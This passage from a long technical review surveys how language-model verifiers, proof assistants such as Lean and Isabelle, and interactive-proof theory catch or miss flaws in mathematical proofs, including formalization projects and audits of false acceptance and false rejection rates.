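With this ensemble, gpt-oss-120b accepted about 86% of the sound proofs in the full IMO-GradingBench and rejected about 86% of the flawed ones, for a d′ of about 2.2. That is a little higher than GPT-5-mini's 1.9 with progressive verification on the same set, but the models differ and the search had used some of these proofs. Naik and colleagues also report that the ensemble reduced both false acceptance and false rejection for the models they tested, which a shift in threshold can't do.

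Naik and colleagues then compared the ensemble with two alternatives. Merging all the prompts into one long prompt worked about as well as an ordinary prompt. Repeating the best single prompt twelve times was less accurate than the ensemble of twelve different prompts, even though they chose the repeated prompt's voting threshold afterwards to maximize its result. Varying the prompts therefore seems to help more than repeating the best one.

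This is a strong alternative to expansion, but it still involves some expansion. One of the specialised prompts has the model list every theorem the proof uses, write out its conditions, and check that the proof verifies each one. Sun's agent must do much the same for outside facts. Another prompt, Proof Repair, comes from the first search and has the model try to fix the proof, then reject it if it needs specific changes. Like expansion, this makes the model write down what it would otherwise fill in silently. Naik and colleagues had seen gpt-oss-120b invent a missing justification and accept the proof. With Proof Repair, the model identified the same gap as an incomplete case analysis.

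### When smaller pieces make a verifier worse

Focusing on small pieces doesn't always help. Mahdavi and colleagues had a model divide proofs into steps and judge each step with the rest of the proof in view. They accepted a proof only if every step passed. This method had higher precision than judging the whole proof at once, but it accepted far fewer sound proofs and was less accurate overall.

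The number of pieces probably explains some of the difference from Huang and colleagues' results. If a check wrongly rejects 2% of sound pieces, independently, a sound proof split into 7 pieces passes 87% of the time and one split into 20 pieces passes 67% of the time. Progressive verification limits this loss by splitting the proof no further than quarters.

Naik and colleagues found that Huang and Yang's step-by-step prompt made models reject many more sound proofs and reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points. They suspect that a model working line by line can miss how the wider argument resolves an apparent problem in one line. But the prompt is also stricter in other ways, so the division into steps may not be the cause.

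A verifier can also divide a proof by what the proof must establish instead of by lines. *Proof Verification Is Obligation Coverage* describes one that extracts obligations, such as a theorem's preconditions or the cases an argument must cover, and checks each of them. On the first 50 proofs of a 300-proof test from IMO-GradingBench, a version of this method raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, or four proofs. But progressive verification remained the most accurate method on all 300, at 90%. Naming the obligations may be useful, but these results don't show that it works better than cutting the text in half.

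### An experiment that could separate the explanations

None of these studies compares expansion with repetition and smaller pieces at the same cost. To do this, an experimenter could give one model the same proofs under four conditions:

| Condition | Where the verifier looks | What it writes before its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated rating | Whole proof | An ordinary critique |
| Piecewise rating | One step at a time, with the whole proof in view | An ordinary critique |
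| Piecewise restatement | The same steps | A detailed paraphrase of the step, about as long as an expansion |
| Piecewise expansion | The same steps | A derivation of the step by the author's route |

Each condition would get the same number of tokens per proof, including the model's reasoning, and conditions that needed fewer tokens would use the rest for further checks. If piecewise rating did better than repeated rating, the cause would be the narrower focus. The restatement condition is included because writing at length about a step may make the model read it more carefully. Expansion would have to do better than both restatement and piecewise rating to show that the derivation itself helps.

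The conditions would also need to reject sound proofs at the same rate, say 10%. The experimenter could use a separate set of sound proofs to set how many objections or failed expansions it takes to reject a proof in each condition, and then compare how many unjustified steps each condition catches and correctly locates.

The flawed proofs should include many whose conclusions are true. The experimenter could make some of these by removing a necessary justification from a sound proof, and others should contain natural gaps that experts have marked. Sun's test had ten flawed proofs, but detecting an improvement from 80% to 85% would take about 470, if two conditions disagree on 15% of them and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

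THUNLP-MT's *pverify*, the public code for Huang and colleagues' study, already includes the single, repeated, chunked and progressive verifiers and records their verdicts and costs. An experimenter would mainly need to add the restatement and expansion conditions.

The hardest part of the experiment might be stopping the rating verifiers from expanding steps. Modern models usually reason at length before they answer, and a model told only to rate a step may derive it anyway. The experiment would work best with a model whose reasoning is visible, so the experimenter could count how often this happens. If rating verifiers catch gaps mainly when they derive the step, that would be evidence for expansion even if the four conditions had similar scores.

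## What changes when a proof assistant checks the expansion?

Sun's agent writes an expansion and then judges whether its own expansion is good enough. With a proof assistant, the language model translates a step into a formal language, such as Lean or Isabelle, and writes a formal proof of it. A small, separate program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every inference follows fixed logical rules, regardless of how confidently the step was worded.

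In a proof assistant, a "goal" is a statement that still needs a proof. If a step depends on a hidden premise, the goal stays open because the statement doesn't follow from the available premises.

### Checking one sentence at a time

Many earlier systems translated a whole proof at once, so one bad line could make the entire attempt fail without showing the user which sentence was at fault. *StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) treats each sentence as a separate small theorem. One example problem is to show that if 1 < x < 2, then √((x − 1)²) + |x − 2| = 1.

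A language model first translates the problem into Isabelle. This gives two premises, h0 (1 < x) and h1 (x < 2), and the equation as the final goal. The system then works through the solution:

1. The first sentence says that √((x − 1)²) = x − 1 because x > 1. The model turns this into a goal, h2, and cites h0. Isabelle's automatic simplifier closes the goal.
2. The next sentence says that |x − 2| = 2 − x because x < 2. This becomes h3, which the simplifier proves from h1.
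3. The last sentence rewrites the expression as x − 1 + 2 − x and reduces it to 1. The simplifier proves this from h2 and h3, which closes the final goal.

After each success, the sentence and its formal version become context for translating the next one. After a failure, the system discards only the failed step. The model can then translate it again, or the user can reword it. The user can also assume the step is true for now and continue, much as Huang and Yang's grader does with a gap.

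If the problem had left out the premise that x > 1, the simplifier could still reduce the first goal to |x − 1| = x − 1, but it could go no further, because the equation is false when x = 0. An open goal, like a failed expansion in Sun's procedure, isn't a flaw witness. A flaw witness requires a formal proof that the step fails, for instance by substituting x = 0.

Hu and colleagues tested StepProof on correct solutions to school word problems, using a model with only 8 billion parameters. With up to ten retries for each failed step, 27.9% of the solutions passed in full. Some sentences that are reasonable in a textbook, such as "Make sure you see why this is the case", contain nothing for Isabelle to prove. On 100 number theory solutions, light editing to remove such sentences and put the others in logical order raised the pass rate from 6% to 12%. These figures mostly reflect a weak translator.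 The test included no flawed solutions, so it didn't measure how often StepProof accepts them.

### Why sound proofs still fail

*LeanSide*, the October 2026 study of a teaching tool for linear algebra, is a better test because the proofs came from students and many were wrong. After translating an assertion, the tool tries to prove it using a small library of prepared lemmas.

The students submitted 137 proofs. Experts judged that 56 were fully correct, 57 had at least one wrong step, and 24 had only correct steps but were unfinished. The tool seldom passed a flawed or unfinished proof, but it wrongly rejected 15 of the 56 correct ones (27%), marking 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete.

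The step-level figures look much better. The tool rejected 40 of the 1,020 correct steps it had translated faithfully, or about 4%. But the proofs averaged about eight and a half steps, so randomly spread errors at that rate would put at least one false alarm in about 29% of sound proofs. The actual figure was 20%, so the false alarms probably clustered in certain proofs.

Some of these failures began with the translation. A student might write P = UΣV without saying that the letters stand for matrices, which any classmate would understand. The translator could then treat them as arbitrary variables, such as real numbers, and the resulting statement might be unprovable.

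Other steps failed because the library lacked a lemma they needed. The researchers had built the library around the solutions they expected, so it could lack lemmas for a student's unusual but valid strategy. A stronger prover might have derived the missing lemma, but the researchers had chosen fast models so that students wouldn't have to wait. The prover stopped after a fixed number of attempts, even if the statement was true and correctly translated.

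A rejection also isn't always very informative. Experts found that 61 of 97 step-level error messages accurately described what was wrong with the step. Many of the others were about a tiny obligation inside a step that the student had thought of as a single move.

### How much the prover may fill in

A formal checker can also accept too much. In *LogicGraph*, Prover9 caught the uncited rule because it could use only the premises that the step cited. LeanSide's prover can use everything given in the problem, along with the lemma library, so it may prove a true assertion by an argument the student never had in mind. This is the same gap-filling problem, except that the prover fills the gap with a valid formal proof.

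The researchers limit this by marking some lemmas as "rubric" lemmas, which students are supposed to state themselves. If the proof of one step uses more than one of these, the tool warns the student about a large jump. If the prover needs more than two to assemble the whole proof, the tool treats the proof as incomplete. This is a neat way to measure the size of a gap, but it needs a rubric, which research papers don't have.

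### When Lean proves a different statement

The kernel checks a proof against the formal statement, which may not mean what the author intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. The claim 3 − 5 = 0 is false for integers, but it becomes a theorem if the translator declares the numbers to be natural.

To guard against silently correcting students' mistakes, LeanSide translates each Lean statement back into English, without using the original, and shows it to the student. The students' judgments matched the experts' on 83% of the unfaithful translations and 87% of the faithful ones. A proof's author can therefore catch most of these errors, but must be available to check the translations. LeanSide also accepted one incorrect step without proof because it misclassified the step as repeating a known fact, and it doesn't check such steps.

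Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MAGENTA*, give the comparison to a language model. Their system starts with a problem in ordinary language and works as follows:

- A reasoning model writes a solution and commits to an answer.
- A second model translates the problem and the answer into a Lean statement, and Lean checks that the statement is well formed.
- A "statement judge" compares the statement with the original problem. It rejects missing hypotheses, altered constants and added assumptions that make the problem trivial, in which case the translator tries again.
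- Once the judge approves the statement, a prover tries to prove it, using the written solution as a plan.
- If Lean rejects the proof, an "error judge" decides whether the fault is in the mathematics or in the code. A mathematical fault goes back to the reasoning model, and a coding fault goes back to the prover.

A final safeguard rejects any proof that changes the approved statement, leaves a placeholder or adds an axiom.

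Leang and colleagues tested the statement judge on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American school contest with numerical answers. With the judge, the system certified 19 answers, all of them right. When it accepted the first well-formed statement instead, it certified only 11 answers, and 5 of those were wrong. Removing the judge probably reduced the number of certified answers because mistranslated statements often have no proof, so the prover spent time on statements it could not prove.

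This is a large effect, even on 30 problems. But the test counts a certificate as false only if the answer is wrong, so a bad translation that happens to contain the right answer counts as a success. The judge is also a rating verifier and has the same weaknesses as other rating verifiers. Leang and colleagues therefore call the result a "soft certificate". The judge's task is still much easier than an ordinary proof critic's, because it only compares two short statements while Lean checks the proof.

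Even a perfect translation of the problem doesn't show that the written solution is correct. The system, using a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, formally proved all six problems of the 2026 IMO, but the written explanations didn't fully match the formal proofs. Leang and colleagues added another judge to flag incomplete explanations. As with Theoria's repairs, the mismatch matters mainly to someone marking the written proof.

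For important results, people can check the statement themselves. In November 2026, five physicists confirmed that OpenAI's roughly million-line formalization of a result about Yang–Mills theory matched the actual problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language.

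The kernel can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since patched, that allowed Lean to accept a bogus proof of the theorem. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, the usual defence is to run a proof through several kernels written separately in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug. This risk seems much smaller than the risk of mistranslation.

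### Fermat's Last Theorem and the enormous theorem

All this matters more now that formal checking no longer seems practical only for homework, which was a reasonable view until recently. In March 2026, Testa argued in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* that AI-written formal proofs were verbose, narrow and hard to maintain, and that they "cannot scale to CFSG-level formalisation". CFSG is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite groups. Its proof runs to about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles.

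Fermat's Last Theorem was formalized first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to formalize it in 2024, and mathematicians expected the work to take years. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the result has 13 million lines of Lean and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. A program confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. By then, progress was so fast that the formalization "hardly caused a stir", according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

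The errors that Anthropic describes were in the agents' own drafts, not in the published proof. Before working on a statement, the agents usually had others check that it was true, and this caught several false ones. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma that a reviewing agent approved. Another agent then found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had checked only by argument. If nobody had noticed, the agents would have wasted their effort, but the theorem would still have been safe because Lean would have rejected any proof of the lemma.

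The agents could also choose their own route. After they proved a result that depends on work by Barry Mazur, one agent reread the finished proof to see which of his arguments they had followed. It concluded that they had used one from 1977, not the 1978 argument that it thought people usually cite. The kernel accepts either argument, so only the final statement of Fermat's Last Theorem had to be translated faithfully. A verifier that has to follow the author's route needs a faithful translation of every step.

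The classification followed in October, seven months after Testa's talk. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. This project did expose errors in the literature. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and dropped hypotheses, but 34 departures from the published record were more serious.

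The worst error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that a key claim in Walter's 1986 proof of the theorem is false, with the group PSL₂(49) as a counterexample. Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to repair the argument with a new theorem. The classification is still true, but a critical error had remained in one of its supporting proofs for 40 years. The dropped hypotheses are hidden premises that specialists had overlooked for decades.

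Testa was therefore wrong about scale, though the complaint about quality has held up better. Anthropic says its code isn't yet in a form Mathlib would accept. Buzzard, however, considers AI-written formalizations robust enough to build on. Untidy code is a minor problem for checking a proof, as long as the kernel accepts it and the statement is right.

Missing library results are also becoming less of an obstacle. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom has since formalized the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work that covers much of algebraic geometry. Formal libraries had been especially incomplete in that field.

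Not every project needs a laboratory's resources. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used about six billion output tokens, but its researchers also formalized Vinogradov's theorem in three days on three personal subscriptions. That theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. LeanSide's 27% false-rejection rate came from fast models and a small library, so a slower system built today would probably do much better on the same proofs, though it would still have to work out what the students meant.

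## Can a verifier write a convincing expansion of a bad step?

When no kernel checks the expansion, a verifier can write a wrong one in ordinary language and still accept the step. It can also write a correct derivation that the proof's author never made.

Suppose a student writes that 16/64 = 1/4 because the 6s cancel. The equation is true, and a verifier can easily derive it by dividing the top and bottom by 16. But the student's reason is invalid, since cancelling the 3s in 13/39 gives 1/9, when 13/39 is actually 1/3. A verifier that accepts this step has checked that the equation is true but hasn't checked that the student's reason justifies it.

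### Repairs, bad citations and shared mistakes

Wu and colleagues found that ordinary judges often fill a gap without noticing, and a verifier that writes expansions can do the same in the expansion itself. Sun's rule against replacing the author's inference is only an instruction in a prompt, so nothing enforces it. Sun warns that an agent working on a step for many rounds may justify a flaw with outside knowledge the author never mentioned. Leaving a hard step open gives the agent more time to understand the author's reason, but also more time to invent a better one. Stronger models are probably more at risk because they can repair more flawed steps.

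Nie and colleagues limit how much a reader may repair. Their grading prompt counts a gap in a step as a critical error if the proof depends on that step and a competent reader couldn't fill the gap using only standard methods. If the student had written 16/64 = 1/4 and given no reason, the step would rightly pass. The limit depends on what an imagined reader could prove, not on what the model can prove. That seems sensible, but the model still has to guess what such a reader could do.

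When a judge rejects a step over a missing premise, Theoria's "convention lift" can add one that specialists would take for granted, and the system records the addition. In the strongest setup that Gupta and colleagues tried on science questions, Theoria accepted 105 solutions, 51 of them with at least one added convention. Of those 51, 40 matched the answer key (78.4%), compared with 52 of the other 54 (96.3%). One added premise only fixed the units of a calculation, but another narrowed a question about high-energy regularization to quantum field theories. The model also supplied its own sources for these conventions, and nobody checked them. The questions that needed a convention may have been harder, so the difference in accuracy doesn't show that the added premises caused the mistakes.

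A verifier can also back a bad step with a bad citation. The cited theorem might not exist, but a real theorem stated with a condition missing is harder to notice. Suppose a proof contains the step "f is continuous on the open interval (0, 1), so it has a maximum there." The verifier writes that a continuous function on an interval attains a maximum, and cites the extreme value theorem in a standard textbook. The theorem and the book are real, but the theorem requires a closed, bounded interval. The function f(x) = x has no maximum on (0, 1), because it gets as close to 1 as you like without reaching it.

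Sun's agent lists the outside results it uses in a "theorem ledger", so a human reader can look up the theorem and spot the missing condition. But Sun says oversimplified theorems from the web still cause errors, and proposes a second, adversarial pass over steps the agent has already verified. In Gupta and colleagues' runs, the judges couldn't search the web, so they had to decide from memory whether a cited source existed.

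The hardest case is a verifier that shares the author's mistaken belief. Writing out the step puts the belief on its own line, but the verifier will probably supply a "proof" of it. Several judges may not help, because models trained on the same data can have the same blind spot about a theorem, as Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge in *Theoria*.

### Errors that no single step shows

A proof can fail even when every expansion is correct. Suppose the problem is to count the subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} that have at most two elements, and the author reads "at most" as "at least". The author adds 10 + 10 + 5 + 1 and gets 26. Every step is right, but the answer to the problem is 1 + 5 + 10 = 16.

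A term can also change meaning during a proof. Suppose a proof defines a "largest" set in a family as one that no other set in the family contains, and correctly states that every finite, non-empty family has a largest set. Ten steps later, it concludes that all the other sets lie inside the largest one. That follows from the everyday meaning of "largest" but not from the proof's definition. If the family consists of {1} and {2}, both sets are largest and neither contains the other. A verifier expanding the later step will catch the error only if it copies the definition, not just the word, into the local context.

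Saldivar and Slivinski state a general limit in *Theoria*. A verifier that works from the trace alone cannot detect an error that leaves all the states S₀, …, Sₙ in the trace unchanged, provided every change still falls within what its justification permits (Δᵢ ⊆ L(jᵢ)). This is because a sound argument and a flawed one that produce the same trace must get the same verdict. Their examples are a misread problem and a drifting term. Theoria has a separate judge compare the initial state with the problem, but the judge can miss a subtle misreading. Formal checking has the same weakness, which is why Leang and colleagues need a judge for the Lean statement.

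Circular reasoning is easier to catch. If two lemmas rely on each other, each may follow correctly from the other. Barkallah and colleagues' format records which modules use which and doesn't allow loops.

The obvious remedy for most other errors of this kind is to read the whole proof at the end. *STELLAR COLOSSEUM* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that does this for long research proofs. The system divides a proof into sections, has models write and review each section separately, and assembles them. A final verifier then checks the complete proof against the original problem. The paper lists what can go wrong even if each section looks plausible: a section may use an earlier result under the wrong assumptions, definitions may drift, a case may be missing, or the conclusion may not match the problem.

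The final verifier must read to the end even after finding a fatal gap, and its prompt includes the warning "A ready local verdict is not itself a proof". It may run code to test a claim but not to repair the proof. The system combines several independent reviews, and one concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, however many reviews approve it. If the defect lies between two sections, the report identifies both sections.

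This final reader is a rating verifier and can fill gaps like any other, so it makes more sense as an addition to step-by-step expansion than as a replacement. Lin and colleagues don't report how many flawed proofs it passes, but they do report a related test on 300 theorems from theoretical computer science. For each theorem, they had to submit either a proof from a run with Gemini 3.1 Pro or one from a run with Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the Gemini 3.1 Pro run's internal verifier chose, 64.7% of the submitted proofs were correct, according to an automated grader. The figure rose to 71.0% when Gemini 3.7 Flash read each Gemini 3.1 Pro proof eight times and they submitted that proof if at least five readings approved it. A different model reading the whole proof seems to catch errors that the original system missed, though the repeated readings may also have helped.

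The results in *Theoria* also suggest that checking steps and judging whole answers miss different errors. On 185 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, Theoria and a Claude Opus judge that rated whole answers each accepted 105 answers. By one count, each accepted eight wrong answers, but only two of these were the same.

### An outside audit of accepted solutions

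The best evidence on how often faulty reasoning gets through is an audit of the 105 solutions that Theoria accepted in Gupta and colleagues' study. The system made three attempts at each of 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, and the accepted solutions cover only 47 of them. Of the 105 answers, 92 (87.6%) matched the answer key.

Outside models then judged whether the accepted reasoning established its conclusion, without seeing the answer key or solving the question themselves. A solution could assert standard facts but had to support the crux of the argument. A GPT-5.6 model read all 105 solutions, found the 20 unsupported and 14 incorrect steps, and accepted the other 71 solutions. A Claude model audited 57 before an interruption ended its run. Depending on how one combines their verdicts, the auditors accepted between 61.0% and 67.6% of the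 105 solutions, at least 20 percentage points below the share with the right answer.

By the published counts, the GPT model rejected 25 of the 92 solutions whose answers were right (27%). Some of these may resemble the cancelled 6s, with a true conclusion and a bad reason. The model rejected a larger share of the solutions with wrong answers, 9 of 13 (69%), so its objections weren't random. But it is much stronger than the models that wrote the solutions, so it might have recognised wrong answers instead of following the reasoning.

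Gupta and colleagues measured how well the auditors agreed using Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of solutions on which two auditors agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each accepts. A kappa of 1 means the auditors always agreed, and 0 means they agreed only as often as expected by chance.

| Auditors | Solutions both audited | κ |
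|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 and Claude | 57 | 0.573 |
| gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-14B | 105 | 0.038 |
| Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b | 105 | −0.005 |

GPT and Claude both accepted 32 solutions and both rejected 14, so they agreed on 46 of 57, or 81%. By chance they would have agreed on about 55%. The smaller open models accepted roughly 89% to 94% of the solutions and rarely rejected the same ones. Kappa tends to be low when both auditors accept nearly everything, so values near zero don't prove that they were guessing. Two of these auditors had also helped produce the solutions. Qwen3-14B wrote the answers and judged the steps, and gpt-oss-20b rewrote the answers as traces. These two models are unlikely to catch their own earlier mistakes when asked again.

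The audit can't show how many of the solutions were sound, because no human expert or proof checker judged them. A rejection may result from bad reasoning, a mistake by the auditor, or the shortened trace, and even strong agreement between auditors wouldn't show which of these was the cause. Gupta and colleagues suggest formalizing some of the solutions and checking them in Lean.

### What interactive-proof theory requires

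In computer science, an interactive proof is a conversation in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions, then accepts or rejects the claim. A good protocol must be complete, meaning the verifier will very probably accept a true claim from an honest prover, and sound, meaning the verifier will very probably reject a false claim whatever the prover says.

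*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts the theory of interactive proofs to a person who questions a language model and may make mistakes. Its central condition is that a passed check counts as evidence only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing it, however the model answered. Asking for clarification may help the person decide what to check next, but the answer doesn't count as evidence. By this standard, the persuasiveness of an expansion is not evidence that the step is correct.

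Suppose a model outputs the claim that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, one of which is that no speaker has two sessions at once. The organizer picks a requirement at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule breaks even one requirement, a correctly performed check has at least a 1% chance of finding a violation, whatever else the model outputs.

Let q be the greatest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c the least chance that the verifier performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

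q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The verifier accepts once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the maximum tolerated risk of accepting a false claim. A false claim passes each check with probability at most q̄, and a failure reduces the evidence to zero, so on average the evidence doesn't grow. Similarly, a gambler who starts with $1 in a game that doesn't favor the player has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so with δ = 0.05 the verifier accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time.

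For a true claim, the chance of acceptance is at least the product of aᵢcᵢ over all the rounds needed, where aᵢ is the minimum chance that the prover answers adequately in round i. More checks reduce false acceptances but give a true claim more chances to be rejected. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a false claim passes a correctly performed check 20% of the time, and the verifier is about 98% reliable. The review then needs between 2 and 11 checks to keep false acceptances below 10% and false rejections below 20%.

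Sometimes no length works. If the organizer checks correctly 90% of the time, then q̄ = 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991, and reaching δ = 0.05 takes 332 passed checks. The guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is then practically zero.

A verifier that expands every step will always expand the bad one, so q can be close to zero. Whether the check works then depends on c, the chance that the verifier recognises a bad expansion as bad. c has to be a guaranteed minimum that holds whatever the prover writes, and Zhang and colleagues stress that an average success rate doesn't provide one. If the verifier shares the author's mistaken belief about a step, c may be 0 for that step, in which case q̄ = 1 and a passed check adds no evidence.

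Some mathematical claims allow checks with a known failure rate. To test whether AB = C for matrices A, B and C, a verifier can choose a random vector r of 0s and 1s and compare A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong product passes five correctly performed checks at most about 3% of the time. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a language model judging an expansion in prose.

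### When the verifier doesn't know what to challenge

In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), language models act as both prover and verifier. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. The verifier can accept, reject, or challenge the weakest claim, and an acceptance counts only if the prover never changed its answer. There is no evidence threshold, so the theoretical guarantees don't apply.

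Sedoc and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A verifier can catch a faulty inference by asking how one step follows from another, even if it doesn't know the answer. To catch a confident false belief, it has to know enough about the subject to doubt it. Zhang and colleagues later split the results by whether the prover's first answer was right:

| Prover and verifier | Benchmark | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
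|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (14.9%) | 101 of 151 (66.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32.1%) | 24 of 96 (25.0%) |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (36.9%) | 158 of 215 (73.5%) |

On the harder benchmark, the answers Haiku accepted were 7.1 percentage points less accurate than the rest. For the stronger pair, accepted answers were 27.9 points more accurate. The 95% interval for Haiku's result runs from −13.9 to +0.1, so its challenges may have been useless rather than misleading. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. This is plausible, but they didn't analyse which claims it challenged.

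Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 GPQA questions. Haiku accepted 12 of these (6.1%), and 18 (9.1%) when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model. Both rates are lower than the 14.9% for Sonnet's own mistakes. The comparison isn't fair, because those mistakes were on questions that were difficult for Sonnet and probably for Haiku too. But a proof verifier is in much the same position, since the errors it has to catch are often ones that another capable model missed.

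Verification works less well when one model is both prover and verifier. When Sonnet did both in a single call, it always accepted its own answer unless the prompt required at least one challenge. With that requirement, the answers it accepted on GPQA were 13.6 points more accurate than the rest. With Haiku as a separate verifier, the difference was about 30 points, even though Haiku is the weaker model.

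Calculating the accuracy difference requires knowing which answers were right, and someone checking a new research proof doesn't know that. This conflicts with Sedoc and colleagues' suggestion that users can tell from a collapse in the difference, without an answer key, that a task is beyond the verifier's ability.

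## How often do these verifiers reject sound reasoning, and what reduces it?

Rates of false rejection vary enormously. On AdvancedMathBench, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected under 4% of the sound proofs and GPT-5.5 rejected 21%. Sun's expansion procedure refused 3 of 11 sound research proofs, LeanSide refused 15 of 56 sound student proofs, and one of Nvidia's trained verifiers refused 69% of the sound proofs in an audit of difficult cases. (Theoria also declines many correct answers, but a correct answer can rest on bad reasoning, so declining one isn't necessarily a false rejection.)

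Strict verifiers reject more sound proofs when the mathematics is harder. Kong and colleagues give separate scores for proofs of 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. GPT-5.5 accepted 53% of the sound proofs in this group, compared with 79% on the whole benchmark, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 78% to 68%. More lenient models hardly changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted over 99%. The sample is small, since the published percentages imply about 46 sound proofs, each judged four times, but GPT-5.5's drop is too large to be chance.

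### Why verifiers object to sound proofs

A verifier can reject a sound proof for leaving out a routine step. In one of Kong and colleagues' examples, a proof shows that a system is stable, meaning roughly that it settles down after a small disturbance. The proof uses a standard linear approximation of the system's equations, and the verifier rejected the proof because it left out the derivation of that approximation.

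Specialists also leave out assumptions that everyone in their field makes. Sun's agent missed one of these, that the diagonal entries are positive, in two of its three false rejections.

Other objections come from a difference in definitions. The Borel sets of the real line are the sets built from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. One verifier rejected a proof that started from closed intervals because it used a definition that starts from open ones. Both definitions give the same sets, because an open interval (a, b) is a countable union of closed intervals whose endpoints approach a and b, and a closed interval is a countable intersection of open intervals that shrink to it.

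A verifier can report an error that doesn't exist, such as division by zero when the author has already shown that the divisor is positive.

Kong and colleagues use two main categories for false rejections. "Over-strict penalization" covers omitted routine steps, equivalent boundary conventions and harmless presentation flaws. "Interpretation mismatch" covers cases like the Borel sets. Of GPT-5.5's 95 false rejections, 94 were over-strict and none were mismatches. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much smaller model, made 17, of which 12 were over-strict and 5 were mismatches. But it also accepted 251 flawed proofs, compared with GPT-5.5's 112.

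Some of the strictness comes from the prompt, which instructs the verifier to treat a claim as correct only if the proof adequately justifies it, and to "judge conservatively" when a plausible step lacks support. But Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the sound proofs with the same prompt.

The benchmark also counts a proof as correct only if experts marked no errors in it, whether fatal or recoverable. GPT-5.5 therefore lost points for rejecting proofs in which the experts had marked no errors, even minor ones.

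The experts may still have missed something. Kong and colleagues' categories describe only the verifier's errors, so none of them covers a correct objection.

### When the label is wrong

Huang and colleagues looked into this possibility. Their progressive verifier, which rejects a proof on any single objection, had turned down some proofs that human graders gave full marks in IMO-GradingBench. The team read 70 of these rejections, made by four models, and sorted them by the quality of the objection:

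| Model | Rejections reviewed | Nonsense | Minor | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

A critical objection identifies a real error that the graders missed, or a skipped step that would be hard to fill. A minor objection points out a typo or an easily fixed slip. A nonsense objection is one where the verifier misunderstood the problem or objected for no good reason.

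The benchmark counts rejections as false both when the verifier invented a problem, as Qwen3-30B-A3B mostly did, and when it found a real one, as Gemini 3 Pro mostly did. GPT-5 is harder to score because many of its objections were minor. By Kong and colleagues' standard, under which a recoverable error is enough to make a proof flawed, GPT-5 was right 18 times out of 20. Huang and Yang's prompt lets a verifier accept a proof with a minor gap, and by that standard GPT-5 was right only about half the time.

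On the full benchmark, GPT-5-mini rejected 15% of the proofs that had received full marks. If the 20 reviewed cases are typical, half of those rejections were correct, so about 7.5% of the full-mark proofs are flawed. GPT-5-mini's true false-rejection rate would then be about 8%, or about 3% if only nonsensical rejections count as false. Judged by these marks, a perfect verifier would appear to reject about 7.5% of sound proofs and would fail a test that allowed only 5%.

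With 10 critical objections in a sample of 20, the true share could be from about 27% to 73%. Huang and colleagues were also judging their own method's output, and they corrected labels only in its favour. Some proofs that the graders marked down may be sound, and a verifier gets credit on the benchmark for rejecting them.

Huang and colleagues argue that their review of GPT-5's rejections supports using the model to label QiuZhen-Bench, their set of university-level proofs. The review supports trusting those rejections, but it can't test how reliably GPT-5 notices flaws, which its "correct" labels depend on.

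### A completeness check that was too lenient

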